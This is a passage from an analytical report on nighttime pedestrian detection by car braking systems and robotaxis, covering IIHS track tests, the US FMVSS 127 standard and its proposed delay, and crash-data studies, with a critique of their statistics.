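Reflective strips unexpectedly stopped two of the cars from slowing for the dummy. At 20 lux, the CX-5 cut its speed by 84% when the dummy wore plain black clothes, but did not slow when the same clothes had strips on them. The CR-V's speed reduction fell from 39% to zero. The light on the black cloth had not changed, so the strips must have interfered with detection. David Kidd, who ran the study, explains that moving strips on the joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, but thinks they probably confounded the cars' sensors. IIHS does not know why. The strips may have been so bright in the headlamps that the cloth between them lost its contrast in the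 processed image, leaving a set of separate moving lines. The detectors' training data may also have included few such figures. Roadway workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, usually on orange or yellow clothing, which IIHS did not test.

Results were sometimes worse in brighter light. With the dummy in white, the CR-V shed 95% of its speed at 10 lux but only 62% at 20, and the CX-5 did slightly worse with each increase. IIHS doesn't explain this, and it may be due to chance. Collision rates of 84% and 88% fit 21 and 22 collisions in 25 runs, the smallest number of runs that gives both percentages. That would be about two runs for each of the 13 combinations of clothing and lighting. The Forester's 82% seems to come from a single run, because the car collided only once and shed more than 80% of its speed in that run. Averaging in a second run with a full stop would have given a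 figure above 90%. With so few runs, one late detection could explain the CR-V's drop from 95% to 62%. It could not explain the results with the strips, for which two cars did not slow at any light level.

Different outcomes can also produce the same average speed reduction. The CR-V's 39% might mean that it always hit the black dummy at about 15 mph, or that it stopped in some runs and didn't brake in others. In the first case, every impact would carry 63% less energy than at full speed. In the second, some pedestrians would be unhurt and the others would take the full impact.

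Before this experiment, IIHS had given the Forester its top grade, "superior", for night-time pedestrian detection and the CR-V the lower grade of "advanced". It had not rated the CX-5. The dummies in the rating test wear black shirts and blue trousers. In the experiment, the CR-V did not slow for a dummy in a reflective jacket, which shows that a good grade with one outfit does not guarantee good performance with another.

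The Forester's record also contrasts with that of the 2019 Subaru Outback, which often failed to brake for a mannequin in the Virginia street-lighting test described earlier. That mannequin stood still, and the cars were four model years apart, so the two tests don't show whether the newer system or the crossing movement caused the difference.

### The US standard and Euro NCAP

IIHS grades cars for buyers, and a maker can sell a car with a poor grade, but Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 is a legal requirement for new cars and light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, issued the standard in May 2024 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. NHTSA included tests in the dark because that is when 77% of pedestrian deaths and about half of pedestrian injuries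 happen.

On the road, the standard requires the system to warn the driver and apply the brakes when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, at any speed above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h (about 6 to 45 mph). On the test track, the car must also avoid touching the pedestrian mannequin. NHTSA runs the dark tests separately with low and high beams, so a system that works only with high beams would fail.

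From 73 km/h, a car with the delay and braking assumed above needs 39 m to stop, or about 31 m on the grippier surface of the US test track. In experiments by Kobbert and colleagues, drivers using low beams had to be within 37 m of a black dummy to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The top of the standard's speed range is therefore close to the highest speed from which a human driver using low beams could stop in time on an ordinary dry road, although the requirement to avoid contact applies only in the track tests.

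Of the three cars in the IIHS experiment, only the Forester avoided the black dummy without added light. With high beams, the CX-5 cut its speed by 68%, which could turn a serious injury into a minor one, but it would still fail the standard's no-contact rule. That rule gives carmakers a clear target, but unlike a test that records speed reduction, it doesn't show how far a failing car is from passing.

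Euro NCAP's night tests for pedestrians use the simulated lit street described earlier, at around 20 lux, so they measure something different from the US dark tests. In the IIHS experiment, the CX-5 slowed by 84% for the black dummy at 20 lux but by only 30% without added light. A car could do well on Euro NCAP's lit street and still hit someone on a country road. The opposite is also possible, since street lighting can reduce the contrast between a pedestrian and the background. Euro NCAP, like IIHS, rates cars for buyers and does not decide which ones may go on sale.

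### What "no contact" requires

Soon after the standard appeared, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, and several individual carmakers petitioned NHTSA to change the pass condition. NHTSA replied in November 2024 with a notice that has the same title as the rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

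The petitioners asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, which amounts to about 55 cm of extra stopping distance for a car braking at 7 m/s². In its one collision, the Forester hit the dummy at about 4.5 mph (7 km/h), which fails the no-contact condition but would have passed with the tolerance. NHTSA refused the request, arguing that carmakers can meet the no-contact condition and that safety requires it.

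The Alliance also pointed to variation in braking. In NHTSA's own research, the time left before impact when the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds, in tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 m in that time. A car timed to stop exactly at the mannequin would, if it braked 0.15 seconds late, hit it at

$$\sqrt{2 \times 7 \times 1.7} \approx 4.9 \text{ m/s},$$

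or about 17 km/h. A carmaker has to plan for this by braking earlier. The cost is that a pedestrian walking towards the road at 5 km/h is then about 20 cm farther from the car's path when the brakes come on, and may still stop at the kerb. NHTSA replied that each maker controls the variation between its own cars, and that the variation in its analysis was an attempt to represent real roads, which say little about what a car can achieve under ideal test conditions.

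The third dispute concerned repeat runs. The petitioners wanted a car to pass if, for example, it avoided contact in five runs out of seven. Suppose a car avoids the mannequin in 90% of runs in each of ten tests. With one run per test, it has a 35% chance of passing all ten. Under the five-out-of-seven rule, its chance rises to 77%. But the looser rule would also allow much worse cars to pass. A car that hit the mannequin in a quarter of its runs would still pass any single test 76% of the time. NHTSA kept the single run, although its standard for ordinary brakes allows several attempts in some tests.

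False braking limits how far carmakers can lower a detector's confidence threshold to meet these conditions. The standard includes two tests for false activation, and it bans a control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off, so drivers would have no dedicated switch for turning off an overcautious system. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court suspended the case that February, at the government's unopposed request, while the new administration reviewed the standard.

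### The proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. Its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes the new dates.

| Manufacturers | Deadline in force | Proposed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Major carmakers | 1 September 2029 | 1 September 2031 |
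| Small-volume manufacturers, final-stage manufacturers and firms that alter new vehicles | 1 September 2030 | 1 September 2032 |

The release describes a notice of proposed rulemaking, under which the dates "would shift", and invites comments for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. Its headline makes the extension sound final, and Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine, treats the new dates as settled. But the comment period can't end before late January 2027, and NHTSA would then have to issue a final rule. On 2 December 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) still gave 2029 as the deadline and described NHTSA as seeking to extend it.

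The agency bases its case partly on tests of 2025 models for the New Car Assessment Program, its five-star rating scheme. NHTSA says preliminary results show that current systems have difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The release gives no figures and doesn't specify how many models NHTSA tested, at what speeds they failed, or whether the low-light failures were light touches like the Forester's or full-speed collisions like the CR-V's. Frequent light touches would strengthen the carmakers' case for a small tolerance, whereas full-speed collisions would mean that many systems still don't detect the pedestrian in time.

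These tests were probably not the original reason for the delay. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* shows that NHTSA was already planning a two-year extension in September 2025. That month, it also postponed adding pedestrian AEB to its star ratings from model year 2026 to model year 2027 (NHTSA, 2025). The Alliance had complained that the agency had not published the pedestrian test procedures and that very few cars would earn the top rating on the original schedule.

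Besides dates, the proposal would clarify how far a test car's speed may deviate from the target and add procedures to check that a car detects faults in its own AEB system. NHTSA also asks for data on whether carmakers can meet the standard, and on false braking and its dangers. The pass condition could therefore change too, although the agency has not proposed a specific tolerance for contact in its release.

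### Whether carmakers could be ready by 2029

NHTSA's position has changed since 2024, when it argued that the law allows it to set standards that force carmakers to develop better technology. It also argued that one tested car had met the requirements without being designed to. That car cost less than the market average. The Alliance replied that the best car in NHTSA's 2023 tests of braking for other vehicles had made contact on at least one run in the hardest condition. One car's success shows that the technology exists, but a carmaker has to certify that every car it sells meets the standard.

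In the notice that Land Line quotes, NHTSA now finds "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" by the current deadline. The agency fears that automakers would have to stop selling some models because they could not certify them. It adds that automakers make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale, so the doubt about the deadline already affects cars planned for 2029.

The carmakers want changes to the standard as well as more time. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report, gives their case. The Alliance argues in its lawsuit that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology. John Bozzella, the group's head, welcomed the proposal but warned that without substantial changes, cars would brake unpredictably and makers might withdraw some models. The group's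 main public example is the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). That example doesn't address pedestrians in the dark, who move far more slowly and present a different detection problem. NHTSA could in principle move the two deadlines separately, but the proposal moves both together.

Evidence of false braking would support Bozzella's warning. But the cases Land Line cites, such as trucks braking for the shadow of an overpass, involve heavy vehicles that the standard does not cover. The Forester shows that a car can brake for nearly every dummy at 25 mph in the dark, but the IIHS experiment did not measure how often it brakes when nothing is in its way.

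Safety groups oppose the delay. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, calls it unnecessary and dangerous. She points out that carmakers had more than five years to comply and that about 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. She also finds it inconsistent that the government is speeding up approval of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking, while delaying the AEB requirement for ordinary cars. The group wants NHTSA to leave the standard's requirements unchanged.

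The 90% figure only weakly supports her case, because a car can have AEB that doesn't detect people at night. Under the voluntary pledge that 20 carmakers made in 2016, a system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Those tests use another vehicle as the target, so a system could qualify without detecting pedestrians. The CR-V and the CX-5 both had pedestrian AEB and still hit the dummy in most of their runs.

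The pace of earlier improvements is a better argument for keeping the 2029 deadline. NHTSA cites IIHS results in which the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models. Carmakers can evidently improve quickly when doing so earns them a better test result. But vehicles are larger than pedestrians and have reflectors, so progress in the dark pedestrian tests could well be slower. Comparable figures for 2025 models, broken down by speed and headlight beam, would resolve much of the disagreement.

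A two-year delay would affect road safety for longer than two years, because cars built between September 2029 and August 2031 will stay in use long afterwards. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries. The agency put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 to $7.26 billion, according to Boursorama. These estimates combine daytime and nighttime crashes, with both vehicles and pedestrians. If many carmakers improve their systems before the law requires it, as Subaru had done by 2023, the estimates also overstate the harm from a delay.

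## How much of the error and crash record falls in darkness

On a test track, every car is tested with the same dummy under the same light. On public roads, traffic, speeds and drivers' condition also change after dark, and each affects the number of crashes. Three quantities are therefore easy to confuse: the share of perception errors that happen at night, the rate of perception errors per mile driven at night, and the share of crashes that happen at night.

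### Shares, rates and miles

A share depends on how much driving takes place at night. If $s$ is the share of errors at night and $m$ is the share of miles, the night error rate per mile divided by the daytime rate is

$$\frac{s/m}{(1-s)/(1-m)}.$$

If a fleet drives 100,000 miles, 25% of them at night, and makes 200 errors, 50% of them at night, it makes 100 errors in 25,000 night miles (4 per thousand) and 100 in 75,000 daytime miles (1.33 per thousand). The night rate is three times the daytime rate, even though only half the errors happen at night. If the fleet drove half its miles at night, the same 50% would mean that the error rate was no higher in darkness.

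*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a driving-simulator study, cites an NHTSA figure of 17.83% more fatal crashes after dark than by day, which means about 54% of fatal crashes happen after dark. If a quarter of miles were driven after dark, the fatal crash rate per mile would be about 3.5 times the daytime rate. But the study also lists alcohol, drowsiness and risky driving by young people among the causes of night crashes, so the ratio reflects those factors as well as darkness. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, attributes the late-night rise in crashes among human drivers to a combination of fatigue, darkness and impaired driving.

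For pedestrians, whether we count deaths or injuries matters as much as which measure we use. According to the NHTSA figures given earlier, 77% of pedestrian deaths but only about half of pedestrian injuries happen in the dark. If a quarter of miles are driven at night, the death rate per mile would be ten times the daytime rate, and the injury rate three times. Both ratios understate how much more dangerous each encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian is at night, because fewer people walk then.

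The share of perception errors that occur in darkness is the hardest of the three to obtain for cars on the road. When a detector misses someone and nothing happens, the miss rarely enters a public record. Image datasets can't fill the gap because their makers choose the mix of scenes. About 40% of BDD100K's labelled images show night, so the night share of a detector's errors on the whole set would partly reflect that choice. NOD's error breakdown covers only low-light photographs, so it has no daytime errors for comparison.

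### Pedestrian braking on lit and unlit roads

Crash studies of driver assistance can avoid part of this difficulty by comparing cars with and without a system under the same light. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, did this for pedestrian AEB on models that offered it as an option. She compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year and, in a second method, compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect. The two methods showed reductions in pedestrian crashes of 25% to 27%.

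IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports on a sample of nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving 2017 to 2020 models. The analysis controlled for headlight quality and for the driver's age and sex. For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also had data on the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning.

| Condition | Odds of a pedestrian crash with AEB |
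|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Artificial light at dawn, dusk or night | 33% lower |
| Night, no artificial light | no difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | no reduction |
| Car turning | no reduction |

AEB worked as well at night on lit streets as in daylight, so time of day alone can't explain its failure on unlit roads. Speed might explain part of it, since unlit roads tend to be fast and AEB also had no measurable effect at speed limits of 50 mph or more. From 50 mph (80 km/h), a car with the half-second delay and firm braking assumed earlier needs 47 m to stop. On a fast, unlit road, the system therefore has to detect a pedestrian from farther away with less light. Light and speed were analyzed separately, so the results can't show how much each contributes.

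The sample on unlit roads must also have been small. If the reduction was about 32% everywhere else and 27% overall, roughly a sixth of the crashes would have had to happen on unlit roads at night. In the detailed subset, that is around 110 crashes, divided between cars with and without AEB. Cicchino reports no evidence that the system was effective in unlit darkness, which is a weaker claim than saying it had no effect. A modest benefit could have gone undetected in so few crashes, but a benefit as large as the one in daylight is less likely to have been missed.

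Unlit roads at night account for a much larger share of pedestrian deaths than of pedestrian crashes. According to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen there. If AEB prevented 32% of the other fatal crashes and none of these, it would prevent about 21% of the total. That figure may be too high, since many of the other deaths happen on fast roads.

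### A later study with more cars

When IIHS published its results, David Aylor, who manages its active-safety tests, pointed out that the systems that did best in its dark track tests were too new to appear in the crash data. A later study might therefore show an improvement. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) examined 2,160 collisions with pedestrians in Sweden between 2012 and 2022.

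The study had no mileage for the individual cars, so it used the number of cars hit from behind as a rough measure of how many such cars are on the road. A car's AEB should not affect how often another vehicle hits it from behind. The table gives the counts for cars known to have pedestrian AEB and cars known to lack it.

| Light | With AEB: pedestrians hit / cars struck from behind | Without AEB: pedestrians hit / cars struck from behind | Reduction |
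|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 271 / 1,072 | 1,032 / 3,252 | 20% ± 12 |
| Darkness | 166 / 283 | 658 / 932 | 17% ± 18 |

In darkness, cars with AEB hit 0.587 pedestrians for every car struck from behind, 17% below the 0.706 for cars without it. The margin of error runs from a slight increase in crashes to a reduction of about 35%, so the result is compatible with either no effect in the dark or the full daylight effect.

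The Swedish result is compatible with Cicchino's because its darkness category combines lit and unlit roads. Over four fifths of the pedestrians were hit where the limit was 50 km/h or less, presumably mostly in towns and therefore often under street lamps. Cicchino had found a clear benefit on lit roads in the dark.

The cars are also not much newer on the whole. They span model years 2012 to 2022, compared with 2017 to 2020 in Cicchino's study. Neither study includes cars as recent as the 2023 Subaru Forester that braked for nearly every dummy on IIHS's dark track. It is still unknown whether such cars hit fewer people on unlit roads.

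Amin and colleagues also found that, among the 713 pedestrians with hospital records, those hit by cars with AEB were hurt about as badly as those hit by cars without it. If the systems often slowed a car without stopping it, injuries should have been milder. The researchers suggest that in each case the system may have either prevented the crash or not braked at all. They add that makers may have set the systems too cautiously in order to avoid false braking.

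The same counts give a rough estimate of how much darkness raises the risk of hitting a pedestrian. For all cars together, drivers hit 0.67 pedestrians for every car struck from behind in darkness, compared with 0.30 in daylight, a ratio of about 2.3. Rear-end crashes are an imperfect substitute for miles driven because they cluster in daytime congestion.

### Automated cars at dawn and dusk

The most quoted figure on light for driverless systems concerns dawn and dusk, and comes from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). The study collected 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation, 1,099 at SAE level 4 and the rest at level 2, and some 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The comparison behind the figure used only 548 level 4 crashes from California. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each one with five crashes of human-driven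 vehicles at the same place, or at a similar one within five miles, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day.

A statistical model then estimated which features distinguished the automated crashes from the human ones. Dawn or dusk had an odds ratio of 5.25 (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 10.8), compared with 1.99 for turning and 0.34 for rain. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras and other sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light, and that long shadows and reflections may interfere with them, but they did not test this explanation.

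Their supplement gives the share of crashes in each kind of light.

| Light | Level 4 crashes in the comparison (548) | All crashes with automation (2,100) | Human-driven crashes (about 35,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 75.6% | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Dark, with street lighting | 21.5% | 20.8% | 27.5% |
| Dark, without street lighting | 0.4% | 4.9% | 0.9% |

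Dawn and dusk account for 2.6% of the 548 crashes, or about 14. In the unmatched data they are less common among automated crashes than among human ones, with an odds ratio of about 0.5, whereas the ratio after matching is five. Such a change is possible because the matched human crashes differ from the full 35,000. But matching by time of day should also have removed most of the differences in light. If an automated car crashes at 6 pm in November and its five human counterparts crashed at around 6 pm on the same weekday, the light differs only if the season does or if the people who filled in the reports judged it differently. The estimate therefore depends on a small number of mismatched groups, and reclassifying a few crashes could change it greatly.

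The second objection is that an odds ratio computed from crashes alone doesn't account for miles driven, so it can't show that automated cars crash more often at dusk. Imagine that human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in both daylight and dusk, while automated cars have 0.5 in daylight and 2.6 at dusk. The odds ratio would be about 5.25 because the automated cars lose more of their advantage at dusk, yet they would still crash less often than human drivers in both conditions. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* reported the figure as an accident rate 5.25 times higher. The paper's abstract encourages this reading by describing automated crashes at dawn and dusk as more frequent than human ones. But Abdel-Aty and Ding write in the methods section that direct comparisons are "still not viable" because the two groups differ so much in exposure.

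The two groups also differ in what counts as a crash. California has required companies that test automated cars to report any collision with injury or property damage, however slight. The automated fleet had about 25 reported crashes per million miles in 2022, calculated from the mileage and crash counts in the study's supplement. The human figure for 2019 is about 0.5, but it covers only fatal and injury crashes. Most of this fiftyfold difference must come from reporting, since Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged in *Rise of the machines* that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of level 4 crashes to the police. Matching by place and time doesn't correct for this.

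The study provides little evidence about darkness itself. Its final model has no term for night, and only about 2 of the 548 crashes happened on unlit roads. In all, 22% of the level 4 crashes happened in darkness, but whether that share is high or low depends on how much of the fleet's driving was in the dark. If 10% of its miles were, its crash rate in darkness was 2.5 times its rate in other light; if 30% were, the rate in darkness was about a third lower.

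### Crash rates hour by hour

Mileage by hour would resolve that ambiguity, but until recently it was missing for human drivers. An earlier Waymo study, *Dynamic Benchmarks*, could adjust for time of day only in San Francisco. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, supplied the missing data using traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic-data company. It compared human drivers' crashes in 2023 in the counties of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 127 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to September 2025.

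Human crash rates on surface streets peaked between midnight and 4 am, at 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on the place and the severity of the crash. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, and fewer with airbag deployments, in every period the researchers examined.

For the overall comparison, Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the human crash rate to match where and when Waymo's cars drove. For example, suppose the human crash rate is 1 by day and 4 at night. Drivers who cover 10% of their miles at night would average 1.3, but with 30% of their miles at night, they would average 1.9, or 46% more. In the actual data, the adjustment for place and time raised the expected human rate by 41% to 71%. Compared with that adjusted rate, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 90% fewer with a serious or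 fatal one.

This is the best available evidence on driverless cars at night, and it is encouraging, but it does not show that Waymo's cars drive as well in the dark as by day. A fleet could keep the same percentage advantage over human drivers at every hour and still perform much worse at night. For example, if its crash rate is always 82% below the human rate, and the human rate at 2 am is four times its average, then the fleet's rate at 2 am is also four times its own average.

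Human drivers are also an easier benchmark late at night, because more of them are drunk or tired. For serious and fatal injuries, Waymo's advantage was statistically significant from midnight to 4 am and from 8 pm to midnight on weekdays. The high human rate at those times makes a difference easier to detect, which may explain the result more than any special ability in the dark. Time of day is also an inexact measure of light, since part of the period after 8 pm is daylight in June. Comparing 7 pm in June with 7 pm in December would better isolate darkness, because the hour and much of the traffic stay the same.

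Waymo drives mainly in cities, where street lamps light many roads, and its cars carry 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to Yeniçağ, a Turkish newspaper. A good record for Waymo at night is therefore weak evidence about a car that relies on cameras alone.

Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo, so their study is not independent, but its crash data come from the federal database, which anyone can examine. Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS, used the same database and counted 736 level 4 crashes through the end of 2024, after removing duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

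They did not break this result down by hour, because official mileage for human drivers is not available by time of day without further assumptions. The result also does not distinguish darkness from daylight. If Waymo drives a larger share of its miles late at night than people do, as Scanlon and colleagues report, the 68% probably understates its advantage over human drivers on the same schedule.

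Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports Waymo's more recent claim of 93% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries over more than 220 million miles. This figure also combines day and night, though most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Waymo says fatal crashes have so far been too rare for a direct comparison, in a statement reprinted by Autonomous Vehicle International. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, according to Teoh and colleagues, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates, even for day and night combined.

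Operating hours can distort a crash comparison in either direction. In 2022, California allowed Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco only between 10 pm and 6 am. Almost all of that paid service's crashes would have happened at night, however well the cars handled darkness. A fleet that stops at midnight avoids the hours when human crash rates peak, so comparing it with the all-day human average makes it look safer. Yeniçağ reports that Tesla has gradually adjusted the hours of its Austin robotaxis since the service started in June 2025, so a crash rate for the whole period would combine different schedules.

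### Night crashes with other causes

Even a correct count of night crashes would include many that darkness did not cause. The best-known example is from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at about 10 pm. Teoh and colleagues name it as one of two crashes that damaged public confidence and ended driverless programmes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, reported in 2019 that the car's radar and lidar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. It also wasn't designed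 to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected the danger about 1.2 seconds before impact, but a one-second delay that Uber had added to prevent needless braking held back the response. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

At about 70 km/h, a car covers roughly 110 m in 5.6 seconds. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, it can stop from that speed in about 37 m, so there was ample room to stop once the sensors had registered her. Darkness may have made her harder to classify from the camera images, and it gave the safety driver less time to see her. But the automated system's main failures were in classification, prediction and the decision to delay braking, and a brighter image would not have corrected the last two.

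NHTSA's investigation of Tesla presents the opposite problem, because its visibility failures are easily mistaken for a count of night failures. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver despite its name. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends (2026). The upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

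Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* lists sun glare, fog and dust as the low-visibility conditions. Sun glare occurs in daytime, and fog and dust can occur at any hour. NHTSA is examining whether the software detects when its cameras' visibility is degraded and warns the driver in time. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla has since updated this function, but an analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

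The analysis is still relevant to darkness because the sun and headlamps blind cameras in a similar way, through saturation and scattered light. It also identifies a weakness that matters at night, which is that a system can't alert the driver to a poor image if it can't recognise one. But nine crashes aren't enough to establish a crash rate. NHTSA notes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, and the analysis doesn't include how many miles drivers covered with FSD in such conditions.

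Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played any part. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the closure, so the scene was not dark, although flashing lights can interfere with a camera. Until investigators release the car's data, this night crash should not be counted as a perception failure.

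According to the newspaper Yeniçağ, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, described low-contrast living things in weak light as the greatest obstacle to driving at night, particularly small, dark animals on grey asphalt. The newspaper paraphrases him in Turkish, so his exact wording is uncertain, and it gives no failure rate.

The remark is physically plausible. A cat 25 cm tall and 45 cm long covers about an eighth as many pixels as the pedestrian in the earlier noise example. If it has the same contrast as her coat, its signal-to-noise ratio at 60 m is 3.3 instead of 9.1, below the value of about 5 needed for reliable detection. The cat does stand below the headlamps' cut-off, where the light is stronger, which helps. Still, the remark is poor evidence about pedestrians, who are larger and whom developers have a stronger reason to label in their training data.

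### The 40% error rate for glare

Ou, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *An Efficient and Lightweight Model for Traffic Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that glare can lower the quality of camera data by 50% to 70% and raise perception error rates to as much as 40%. They did not measure either number themselves but cite a 2026 article on vehicle sensors by Kumar, Rattan and Mondal in the journal *Measurement*.

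The 40% figure can't be checked or compared as quoted, because it has no stated definition, camera, detector, confidence threshold or daytime value. It could be the share of objects that a detector misses, the share of its boxes that are wrong, or the share of images with at least one mistake. The phrase "as high as" suggests that it is the worst case from a range. The loss of 50% to 70% in "quality" also has no stated unit.

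Ou and colleagues trained the small detector YOLOv8n on night images from BDD100K. At their chosen settings, it missed 58.3% of the objects in the night test set, with or without glare. It missed 69.5% on daytime images, probably because it had trained only on night scenes. Anyone who compared the two rates without knowing about the training would conclude that darkness improves detection. Their changes to the detector lowered the share of objects missed at night only to 56.5%, although its AP50 rose from 0.515 to 0.566.

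Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that in AAA track tests, recent pedestrian AEB systems failed to detect an adult dummy about 40% of the time after dark. This figure is a failure rate per test run for a handful of complete cars, and it can't be converted into errors per mile or a share of crashes. It also doesn't measure the effect of glare.
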